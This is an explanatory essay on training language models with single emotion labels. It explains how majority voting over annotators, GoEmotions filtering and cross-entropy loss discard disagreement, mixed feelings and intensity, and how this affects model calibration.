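# Single-Label Emotion Classification as a Way to Align Language Models with Human Emotion

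## Single-label emotion training and what it is meant to achieve

In single-label emotion classification, a program assigns a text exactly one emotion from a fixed list. Developers train language models on texts labelled this way, hoping that a model which learns to name people's feelings will also understand them better. Suppose such a model receives the message "Oh great, they moved the meeting again." The writer may be annoyed, amused at something the whole office jokes about, or both, or may only be passing on news in a dry tone. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a sarcastic Reddit comment that one reader may take as amusement, another as annoyance and a third as neutral.

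A single-label model assigns one emotion to each text. If it answers "annoyance", that label doesn't indicate how annoyed the writer is, whether the writer is also joking, or whether some readers interpreted the text differently. The model may well compute a probability for every emotion before answering, but training treats one category as correct and all the others as wrong.

### How the training works

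A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains this pretrained model on inputs paired with the outputs it should give, in this case messages paired with emotions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a common first stage of alignment, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that SFT scores the model only on the output tokens. The message about the meeting would therefore serve as context, and the model would be scored only on how well it predicts the word "annoyance".

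There are two usual set-ups. In one, developers put a classification head, a small extra layer, on top of the model. The model turns the message into a long list of numbers, its hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, and the head holds a list $\mathbf{w}_c$ of the same length for each emotion $c$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives each emotion a score, and the highest score wins:

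$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_c$$

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) used this kind of set-up to fine-tune BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort online comments into six emotions plus neutral.

In the other set-up, the model writes the emotion word as it would any other word. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) compared the two set-ups in *From Generative to Discriminative*, using a single model that takes in speech. Their prompt tells the model to output exactly one label, with no explanation. They point out that the set-ups are closely related, because a language model already holds one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary and selects the next word by the same multiplication. The head learns new lists, one per emotion, so it can only answer with one of those emotions.

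The head did better in 10 of the researchers' 14 configurations, measured by macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. On IEMOCAP, a collection of dialogues between pairs of actors, it raised the score from 70.06 to 72.80 out of 100 when the model used speech alone. On MELD, a collection of lines from the television series *Friends*, the head helped with speech alone but not when the researchers added error-prone automatic transcripts. These differences are modest, and the model's answer is still a single emotion label.

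Developers choose to use single labels in the training data; fine-tuning does not require them. *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) added a multi-label layer to Mistral 7B and other language models so that one text could receive several emotions. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) trained models of a similar size to write out their reasoning before choosing one of four options, so they could still mention a second feeling in the reasoning.

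Single-label training has practical advantages. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark of emotion recognition from speech, found that supervised fine-tuning improved one speech model over its best prompt on 34 of 36 test sets, by an average of 23.7 points of macro F1. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.0 on acted recordings but only 40.1 on recordings from everyday settings. These scores measure agreement with a dataset's labels, so they don't show whether the labels described the feeling well. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) argue against categorical labels in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, but they acknowledge that categories give annotators and systems a shared vocabulary, and that a call centre or a driver-monitoring system can easily attach a rule to each one.

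### Three accounts of emotion in psychology

The lists of emotions come from psychology, where researchers disagree about what such a list should contain and whether to have one at all. The oldest of the three relevant accounts is Paul Ekman's, which proposes a few basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In one of its founding studies, participants matched short stories to photographs of faces. Many emotion datasets still use Ekman's six emotions or a small variation on them. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) object that such short lists combine distinct states, for instance by counting frustration as anger.

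James Russell's 1980 account replaces the list of emotions with two continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and activated, while contentment is pleasant and calm. Russell arranged emotion words in a circle around a neutral centre. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) summarises more recent work, in which researchers often prefer a V shape with neutral at the bottom, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to come with high arousal. In either layout, a label like "annoyance" covers a region and doesn't specify an exact position within it.

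The third account keeps the categories but makes them more numerous and less sharply separated. For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner showed people 2,185 short videos and asked what they felt. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, which reuses the data, 853 people took part; some said yes or no to each of 34 emotions, while others rated the clips on 14 scales such as valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found 27 distinguishable kinds of experience with fuzzy boundaries between them, so that anxiety, for example, shades into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust.

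The number 27 depends heavily on method. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which two of them had people rate the same videos on 28 continuous scales and found three dimensions. That study kept only the dimensions that account for most of the variation in the ratings, while Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that people reported reliably, however little variation it explained. Other critics, led by Lisa Feldman Barrett, suspected that the 2017 analysis favoured the categories it began with. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) replied that their procedure finds dimensions without assuming them. They added that a video's ratings on valence, arousal and the other general scales are not enough to predict the emotions people reported, whereas the reported emotions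 largely predict those ratings.

Lin and colleagues consider both analyses defensible and observe that the three accounts set out to explain different things. Ekman studied signals in faces, Russell the meanings of words, and Cowen and Keltner the feelings that videos evoke. The dispute matters less for single-label training than it might seem. Emotion words carry information that two scales miss, which favours labels. But only Ekman's account gives any support to sharp borders between them, and nobody in this debate claims that a person can feel just one emotion at a time.

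### GoEmotions

Much of the research on emotion in language models relies on one dataset, *GoEmotions*, which Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, including Cowen, built at Google (2020). It contains 58,009 English Reddit comments, each 3 to 30 tokens long. The team knew of no earlier research that had identified the main emotion categories for text, so they borrowed candidates from work on video and speech, let annotators suggest others, and dropped those that were rare or too hard to tell apart. The final set has 27 emotions plus neutral. Twelve of the emotions are positive, eleven are negative, and four, including surprise, are ambiguous.

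Three annotators read each comment, and two more joined when the first three had no label in common. All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. They saw only the text of the comment, not its author or forum, and had to identify the emotions the writer was expressing. They could choose several emotions, and were told to choose neutral when they were not certain of any. An annotator could therefore have labeled the meeting message with both amusement and annoyance.

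GoEmotions was originally a multi-label dataset, and the BERT model that Demszky and colleagues trained on it could assign several emotions to one comment. Before training, they removed every label that only one annotator had chosen, which left 43,410 training comments. To create a single-label version, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, kept only the 36,308 of these with exactly one remaining label. This discarded about one comment in six, including those in which annotators had agreed on two emotions. Annotators may still have disagreed about the comments that were kept, because any label chosen by only one of them had already been removed.

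The filtered set is also very uneven. Neutral accounts for 12,823 of the 36,308 comments and grief for 39. A model that never predicted grief would lose almost no overall accuracy, which is one reason researchers also report macro F1.

### Five kinds of emotional nuance

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) says that labels such as joy, sadness, anger and fear give a more nuanced understanding of feeling than positive, negative and neutral do. This claim is fair but limited, because "nuance" covers several separate abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

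First, emotions vary in *intensity*. The person whose meeting moved may be faintly irritated or furious. GoEmotions captures a little of this through neighbouring categories, defining annoyance as mild anger and grief as intense sorrow, but it has no degrees within a category.

People have *mixed feelings* when they feel more than one emotion at the same time, such as annoyance and amusement. Mixed feelings seem to be common. In the diary study *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students*, participants selected an average of 2.39 items per entry from a list. This figure probably overstates how often emotions blend, because the list included states that many people would not call emotions, such as "concentrated" and "tired", and "tired" was the most frequent choice. Short texts can also express mixed feelings. In Google's public introduction to the GoEmotions dataset, Alon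 and Ko (2021) show a text message that expresses excitement, approval and gratitude at once.

*Similarity between emotions* affects how serious a mistake is. If "annoyance" is the right label for the meeting message, "anger" is a smaller mistake than "gratitude", which suggests that the model took the sarcasm literally. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong labels equally. Demszky and colleagues found that ratings of annoyance and anger rise and fall together, as do those of nervousness and fear.

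*Disagreement between people* occurs when readers of the same text infer different emotions from it. It differs from mixed feeling, though the two are easily confused, and either can occur without the other. For example, three readers may each be sure of a different single emotion, or all three may agree that the writer feels two. A model handles disagreement correctly if it can predict which messages will divide readers, and in roughly what proportions.

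Finally, *individuals differ*. One colleague writes "oh great" only when angry, and another writes it about everything. The message alone doesn't show which colleague sent it, so the model needs information about the sender. The diary study also found wide variation between individuals, with some participants averaging about one item per entry and one averaging almost nine.

### Three meanings of "align"

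To call a model aligned with human emotion is to compare it with some human standard, and researchers have used at least three.

One possible target is the judgement of a population. For each GoEmotions comment, Inoshita and colleagues measure how far each emotion's share of the annotators' votes is from its share of a language model's repeated answers. If readers of the meeting message split evenly among annoyance, amusement and neutral, a well-aligned model's answers would split the same way. The choice of population matters a good deal, and the GoEmotions votes come from 82 people in India reading comments from a site whose users, as Demszky and colleagues note, lean young and male.

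Another standard is the judgement of one person, usually the writer. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) collected Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotion, covering 251 emotions, and tested whether language models could predict the word the writer had used. This was difficult for the models, and it can be difficult for a crowd of strangers too. If most readers hear annoyance in a message that its author meant as a joke, a model cannot match both the crowd and the author.

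The last goal is a good reply. Alon and Ko list empathetic chatbots first among the uses they hope for, and a person who tells a chatbot about a bad day rarely wants their emotion classified. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) borrows a distinction from research on human empathy between representing someone's emotional state and producing a fitting response. In the small Llama model it examined, the middle layers contained information about the emotion, but the replies preserved the emotion only partly, and least when it was negative. Preserving the emotion is an imperfect measure of a good reply, since a good reply to a frightened person may well be calm. Still, the result shows that a model can hold information about a feeling without carrying it into its reply.

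Single-label training may suit one of these goals but not another. A company that wants to count angry complaints needs little more than how people would usually interpret each message, so one label may be enough. A chatbot answering the person whose meeting moved has to detect whether that person is joking and then write a suitable reply. The evidence on labels, losses and replies therefore has to be assessed separately for each goal.

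## What is lost when several people's judgements become one label

The people who build a dataset usually ask several readers to label each text, then combine their answers into one label. Suppose five readers see the message "They gave my desk away while I was in hospital" and each picks the emotion they think the writer is expressing. Three pick anger, one picks disgust and one picks sadness. The dataset's builders keep the most common answer, so the message enters the training data with the label "anger".

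### From five readers to one label

Information is lost at every stage of producing the single label, starting when each reader chooses an answer. A reader who finds a message mostly angry and a little sad has to leave out the sadness if the form allows only one answer. Many forms also have no place to record how strong the anger is or how sure the reader feels.

The builders then count three votes for anger, one for disgust and one for sadness. This tally no longer shows who chose what, so nobody can check later whether the reader who picked disgust picks it for every unpleasant text. Dividing each count by the number of readers gives the vote distribution, which here is 0.6 for anger, 0.2 for disgust and 0.2 for sadness. The distribution no longer shows how many readers there were. Three votes out of five and sixty out of a hundred both give 0.6, although the larger group is much better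 evidence of how people in general would read the message.

Finally, the builders set the largest share to 1 and the others to 0. The resulting majority label would have been the same if all five readers had picked anger.

Entropy measures how spread out the votes were before that last step. If $p_k$ is the share of votes for category $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

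For the message about the desk, anger contributes $0.6 \times 0.737 = 0.442$ bits, and disgust and sadness each contribute $0.2 \times 2.322 = 0.464$, so the total entropy is about 1.37 bits. The majority label has an entropy of 0, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, a three-to-two split 0.97, and five different answers 2.32.

Entropy is itself a summary that leaves out which emotions the readers chose. Three votes for anger, one for joy and one for gratitude would also give 1.37 bits, though that would be a much stranger disagreement about someone losing their desk.

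### Why most GoEmotions texts carry one label

When Inoshita and colleagues went back to the individual votes in GoEmotions, they found that all the annotators had chosen the same emotion for only 13.6% of texts. For 80.0% the annotators agreed in part, and for 6.3% no two of them shared any label. A developer who saw only the final labels could easily think that the annotators usually agreed, because about 84% of the training comments (36,308 of 43,410) have a single label.

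The two figures are compatible because Demszky and colleagues kept every label that had at least two votes when they filtered the data before training. The table shows the filter's effect on invented votes.

| Annotators' choices | Labels that survive | Entropy of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| anger; anger; anger | anger | 0 bits |
| anger; anger; amusement | anger | 0.92 bits |
| anger; annoyance; amusement; then, from two extra annotators, anger; sadness | anger | 1.92 bits |
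| anger and annoyance; anger; annoyance | anger and annoyance | 1 bit |
| anger; annoyance; amusement; then, from two extra annotators, sadness; neutral | none, so the text drops out | 2.32 bits |

The texts in the first three rows all get the single label "anger", but the annotators agreed only on the first. For the third, three of the five annotators didn't choose anger.

The published figures also imply that annotators were unanimous on at most about one in six single-label texts. Unanimous texts always pass the filter, which kept about 93% of all comments, so they make up about 15% of what remained. Even if all of them have a single label, they are only about one in six of the single-label texts. For the other single-label texts, the label doesn't show that at least one annotator chose a different or additional emotion.

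Three people can agree on a label even when a text is ambiguous. If one person in five would read a comment as sad and the rest as angry, three randomly chosen readers will all answer "anger" about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

The individual votes are still available. Demszky and colleagues published every annotator's ratings for all 58,000 comments, including about 4,000 that lacked agreement, which they thought likely to contain ambiguous and difficult cases. Developers can reconstruct the vote distribution and even train on it as a soft label, so using one label per comment is their choice.

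### Texts on which no emotion wins

Some texts have no majority label. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports that in EmotionLines, a corpus of conversations with five raters per utterance, the raters disagreed on 72.6% of utterances and reached no majority on 14.3%. Annotators also disagree about recorded speech. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports that they failed to agree on a label for 25% of samples in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues, and for 19.4% in an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, a large collection of clips from English podcasts.

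MSP-Podcast gives these clips an additional label, "mixed", which at least marks them as contested, according to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026). *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports that a public competition on the same corpus left them out of its test set. That makes scoring simpler, but the scores then cover only the clips on which listeners settled on an answer.

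The latest release, MSP-Podcast 2.0, contains 267,905 clips, each with at least five annotators. In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) calculated the entropy of the votes for every clip and divided it by $\log 9$, the maximum for nine categories, to get a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part of MSP-Podcast 2.0 | Clips | Median entropy (0 to 1) | Clips above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
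| Training | 169,190 | 0.437 | 20.4% |
| Development | 34,399 | 0.452 | 25.2% |
| Test 1 | 46,286 | 0.451 | 25.9% |
| Test 2 | 14,822 | 0.481 | 33.5% |

The five votes about the desk score 0.43 on this scale, so the typical training clip is about as contested as that message, with three listeners choosing one emotion and two choosing others. A fifth of the training clips score above 0.6, which is roughly the score when two listeners agree and the other three each give a different answer.

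These comparisons are approximate. Listeners could name secondary emotions as well as a main one, and Omidi and Hansen included both, which raises the entropy. They also warn that entropy from so few annotators is an imperfect guide to ambiguity. Five single votes can produce only seven different entropy values, so one changed vote can change a clip's entropy a lot.

Omidi and Hansen found more disagreement about fear, disgust, contempt and surprise clips than about neutral and happy ones. Replacing the votes with one label therefore loses the most information in the categories that already tend to have the fewest examples.

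### What vote shares leave out

Keeping the vote distribution preserves the minority answers and the size of the majority, but it still loses some information, as Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) show in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*. They compare three ways three annotators might respond to the same passage.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
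|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feeling | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, one annotator thinks the passage expresses two emotions. In the middle row, each annotator sees only one emotion, but they disagree about which. The bottom row gives the same shares only if the blank counts as a "no". If it counts as missing, the shares become 1 and 1/2. The majority label is "fear" in all three cases.

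The difference between mixed feelings and competing readings appears in real annotations too. Öhman and colleagues studied sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, for which annotators could choose up to three emotions each. When one annotator chose fear, another was 1.5 times as likely as usual to choose anticipation. Yet each annotator chose both emotions for the same sentence less often than chance would predict. They apparently treated fear and anticipation as competing readings of a dangerous moment. The annotators also chose anger and disgust as alternatives to each other, but each combined those two more often than chance would predict. A model trained only on vote shares could not learn that these two pairs differ.

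Vote shares are also easy to mistake for amounts of feeling. If 60% of readers choose anger for a text and 40% choose sadness, the shares show how the readers divided, not that the writer felt 60% anger and 40% sadness, or that the anger was moderate. If everyone who reads a complaint finds it slightly angry, anger gets 100% of the votes. If three of five readers find a message furious and the other two take it as a joke, anger gets only 60%, although those three see far more anger in it than anyone sees in the complaint.

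Separating disagreement over whether an emotion is present from disagreement over how strong it is requires asking readers about strength directly. In the English part of BRIGHTER, a multilingual emotion dataset, between 5 and 30 people rated the strength of six emotions in each of 5,655 texts on a scale from 0 to 3. Öhman and colleagues used these ratings to measure disagreement over presence and, among readers who found an emotion present, over its strength. Disagreement over presence was about twice as high for fear as for anger, while disagreement over strength was similar for all six emotions. Readers can therefore disagree about whether a text expresses fear even when those who see fear largely agree on how strong it is.

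Vote shares do reflect intensity slightly, because strong feelings are easier to recognise. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, asked three annotators whether each of 700 sentences was emotional, how strong the emotion was, and how confident they were in their answer. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero for sentences they rated as weak (0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement) and rose to 0.30 for those they rated as strong. The three annotators were also more confident when they rated the emotion as stronger, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.64.

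Annotators' confidence that a text is emotional is too loosely connected to their ratings of its intensity for one to replace the other. All three annotators were highly confident that a line about someone having "such an interesting life" was emotional, but all three gave it the lowest intensity. Troiano and colleagues also worry that people asked to rate intensity may partly be reporting their own confidence, which would affect models trained on intensity ratings as well.

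### The writer's feeling and the reader's guess

Even a complete record of the votes shows only how readers interpreted the text. GoEmotions asked annotators which emotions the writer was expressing, without checking their answers with the writers. The person who lost the desk may have felt mainly hurt. If so, majority voting removed the most accurate vote, the only one for sadness.

Two studies have compared readers' labels with writers' own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own posts and mark every emotion they had expressed, using the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached a macro F1 of 0.32 out of 1, and readers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Some of the misses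 must be close, because the 28 categories overlap and a reader who marks "anger" where the writer marked "annoyance" gets no credit. Still, these scores are low for labels that are treated as the correct answers in training.

Readers do much better when the text describes an emotional event and the list of emotions is short. The enISEAR dataset contains 1,001 short accounts of events that made their writers feel a given emotion, with the emotion word removed. Five readers tried to identify the emotion from seven options. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found that individual readers were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. The majority choice was wrong for 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's.

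This supports majority voting, which recovered the writer's emotion more often than a single reader did. But the majority still missed about one text in five, even though the writers had set out to describe a particular emotion. Adding readers helps only when their mistakes differ. If most people read anger in a message written in grief, the majority label will be wrong, and collecting a hundred votes instead of five will make it look more certain.

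The gap between men and women is a separate problem because one label can be less reliable for some writers than for others. The statistical evidence for this gap in enISEAR's majority labels is weak (P = 0.047), but Smirnov and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran automatic classifiers on more than a million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood.

The difference between what a writer felt and what readers think the writer felt matters little to a developer who only wants to predict how readers will take a message. But a chatbot that responds to the writer needs the writer's own account of the emotion, and readers' votes can't provide that, however they are processed.

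### Disagreement as information and as error

Majority voting makes sense when a question has one right answer and people occasionally make mistakes. If each of three annotators independently mislabels one text in ten, fewer than three texts in a hundred will be mislabelled by at least two of them.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts this reasoning for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but argues that it fails for much of language. Annotators may give different answers because a text is ambiguous, they are unsure, they truly disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank calls this human label variation, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two answers can't both be right. On this view, the spread of answers is information about the text, and when a dataset discards it, researchers build models with one preferred answer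 and then test them against that same answer.

A case from *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) supports Plank. Three raters read the same statement by a software developer. One chose fear because of the word "feared", another chose sadness because of "too bad", and the third chose anger because "struggle" sounded annoyed. It is hard to call any of them careless, since each relied on words in the text. The project still required one label per statement, so the raters met to agree on one.

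Other differences are mistakes, and Plank concedes that telling the two kinds apart is an unsolved problem. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *VariErr NLI* by letting annotators reconsider. They studied inference rather than emotion. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

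For 37.6% of the sentence pairs, annotators rejected at least one of their own labels. After the researchers removed those labels, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8. So by the annotators' own standards, a good deal of the variation was error, but most of it was not. One can't assume that emotion labels contain the same share of errors, because the researchers deliberately chose sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and annotators who had just read three other people's reasons may have been persuaded to reject labels that weren't mistakes.

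*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) is the most detailed attempt for emotion. Three research assistants were asked to label all 1,677 Hemingway sentences. Two of them gave the same first emotion for 42% of sentences and shared at least one emotion for 62%, so about a third of their apparent disagreements about the first emotion came from listing emotions in a different order or leaving some out. The third assistant gave an emotion for only 184 sentences and left most of the others blank, even though the form had a "no emotion" option.

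If those blanks are counted as "no emotion", this assistant seems to disagree with the others about almost everything, with agreement of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 sentences the assistant did label, agreement rises to between 0.38 and 0.39. Ohman and Koufakou conclude that the blanks reflect limited engagement with the task rather than an unusual reading of Hemingway.

Öhman and colleagues were more cautious in their later analysis. The other two assistants' agreement with each other also rose on those 184 sentences, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the sentences may simply have been easier. Discarding the sparse annotator's answers altogether made the classifiers slightly worse, which suggests that some of those answers were useful. The researchers could investigate this only because they had kept each person's answers and had recorded blanks separately from "no emotion". A majority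 label removes both careless answers and reasonable minority readings, so nobody can tell them apart later.

Some differences between annotators come from their labelling habits rather than from slips or from how they interpret a particular text. Öhman and colleagues compared each GoEmotions annotator with others who had read the same comments. Most chose about as many labels as the others did, but a few habitually chose far more, including one who averaged almost two extra labels per comment. Annotators also differed in which neighbouring emotions they combined. The same person might tend to combine anger and annoyance, for example, but keep fear and nervousness apart. Whether a comment gets one label or two therefore depends partly on which of the 82 annotators read it.

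## What the training loss learns from one label

The model receives the message about the desk with only the label "anger", not the choices of the readers who picked disgust or sadness. During training, the model gives each emotion a probability. A formula called the loss compares those probabilities with the label and produces a number that is larger when the prediction fits worse. The training software then adjusts the model slightly to lower this number, and repeats the process for the other texts in the dataset.

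### The loss for a hard label

The model first computes a score $z_k$ for each emotion $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy. If $t_k$ is the target probability of emotion $k$, then

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \ln q_k$$

A hard label sets $t$ to 1 for the labelled emotion $y$ and to 0 for every other, so only one term survives:

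$$L = -\ln q_y$$

If a text is labeled anger and the model gives anger a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. It would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which finite scores cannot produce, so raising the probability of anger always lowers the loss on that text. The same formula applies when a language model writes the emotion as a word, but the probabilities are then over the tokens in its vocabulary instead of the emotions.

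The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each score. For cross-entropy it is simply the prediction minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - t_k$$

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient. Here are two models' predictions for a text labelled "anger", omitting the other emotions because their predictions are close to zero.

| | Anger | Annoyance | Joy | Loss |
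|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Gradient on each score | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | |
| Second model's probabilities | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Gradient on each score | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | |

If two models give the labeled emotion the same probability, but the first puts the rest on annoyance and the second puts it on joy, the loss is the same for both, although annoyance is a much smaller mistake. The gradient also pushes each wrong emotion down in proportion to its current probability, so in the first model the whole downward push falls on annoyance, the closest alternative to the label.

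Replacing the logarithm in cross-entropy with the Brier score would not fix this. Both are scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast after the outcome is known. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logarithmic score is the only one that is both strictly proper and local. Strictly proper means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true probabilities, and local means that the score depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between prediction and target, is strictly proper but not local. It gives both models in the table a penalty of 0.32, and it would give 0.24 to a model that split the remaining 0.4 evenly between annoyance and joy. The Brier score therefore depends on how concentrated the wrong probability is, but it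 still treats annoyance and joy alike. Any information about which emotions resemble each other has to come from the target or from an extra term in the loss.

### How hard labels can still give graded predictions

The argument so far concerns one text, but a model trains on thousands, so it need not answer "anger" with near certainty every time. Similar messages produce similar activations and so get similar probabilities. If some of those messages are labeled "anger" and others "disgust", training on them pushes the same scores in opposite directions. When a share $p_k$ of them carries label $k$, the average gradient for that label's score is $q_k - p_k$, which is zero when the model's probability $q_k$ matches the share.

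Language models get their general abilities from this kind of averaging. In pretraining, each passage shows only the word that came next, so every target is a hard label. Yet the models learn to spread their probability over several plausible words. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. In a calibrated model, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

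How closely the spread in an emotion model matches the spread among people depends on how the dataset's builders chose each label. Suppose 60% of people would read a certain kind of message as angry and 40% as disgusted, and the builders ask five people about each message and keep the majority. Anger wins if at least three of the five choose it:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

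About 68% of such messages therefore carry the label "anger" and 32% carry "disgust", so training pulls the model's probability for "anger" towards 0.68 rather than 1. If the builders kept one randomly chosen vote per message instead, training would pull it towards 0.60. Both methods produce hard labels, so the majority rule alone causes the shift from 0.60 to 0.68. The table gives the figures for other splits and numbers of readers, assuming that readers answer independently and choose between two emotions.

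| People who would say anger | One random vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

When a model is trained on majority votes, adding annotators makes its probabilities less like the distribution of their answers. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this for a simple model with two categories. Its probabilities roughly match the chance that a majority picks the right label, and its scores are too large by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of annotators.

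They also give a good reason to use majority votes. If annotators don't fit the model's assumptions, for instance because some are much less reliable than others, a model trained on every vote can stop getting better at picking the winning category as annotators are added, whereas one trained on majority votes keeps improving, though slowly.

The distortion is larger when readers divide among three emotions. Suppose people would read messages like the one about the desk as the five readers did, with 60% choosing anger, 20% disgust and 20% sadness. In a new panel of five, anger gets the most votes 68% of the time, disgust and sadness each do so about 6% of the time, and the remaining 20% are ties. If the builders drop the ties, 85% of the remaining messages are labeled "anger" and only 7% are labeled "sadness". A model trained on them would give sadness about a third of the 20% probability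 it should have.

### When the averaging fails

The averaging works only if many similar texts have different labels and the model does not memorise them one by one. Rare emotions often have too few such texts. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text. On one dataset, it needed at least 25 examples of a rare category to predict that category at all, and about 100 to do so with some accuracy. Single-label GoEmotions has only 39 examples of grief. The thresholds may differ for emotions, but a model trained on so few examples may barely learn to predict grief, let alone how often readers disagree over whether a text expresses grief or sadness.

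Memorising undoes the averaging even for common emotions. A large model can pick up on details that distinguish one comment from all its neighbours. The neighbours' labels then no longer limit the prediction, and the loss is again lowest when the model gives that comment's label a probability of 1.

Repeated passes through the data, called epochs, make this more likely. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing a new vote for each example at every epoch has the same expected loss as training on the full vote distribution. They also tested keeping each draw for longer, using small photographs that many people had labelled. The model's average loss against the full set of human votes was 0.503 with a new draw at every epoch, 0.546 when each draw lasted 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. A dataset that stores one vote per text never gets a new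 draw, so the 0.60 in the example above holds only as long as the model learns from groups of similar texts. Developers who fine-tune language models usually make far fewer passes than the 200 in this experiment and start from a pretrained model, so the damage should be smaller.

It is less clear how soon a language model begins to memorise. Tänzer and colleagues replaced some of their training labels with random ones and found that BERT first learned the general patterns, then changed little for several epochs, and only then memorised the false labels. With 30% false labels, stopping training during those middle epochs lowered performance by only 0.9%. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order for models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers. The models at first gave the correct answers even to those sums, and learned the wrong ones later.

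Models may memorise wrong labels sooner when the errors come from real people. *NoiseBench* (2024), which also studied the labelling of names, found that models memorised real annotation errors immediately and simulated errors only after a delay. One likely reason is that human errors follow patterns, which makes them easier to learn than random errors. People who label emotions also have habits and shared misreadings, so their errors are probably more like the real errors than the random ones.

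### Confidence late in training

Longer training can make a model overconfident even before it memorises much. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked several image classifiers and Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. Calibration was best early in training, and further training raised accuracy slightly but made calibration considerably worse. By the end of ordinary training, one image classifier was almost as confident on pictures it had been uncertain about early on as on those it had been confident about. The equivalent in an emotion model would be almost equal confidence on a message that everyone reads as angry and one that readers disagree about.

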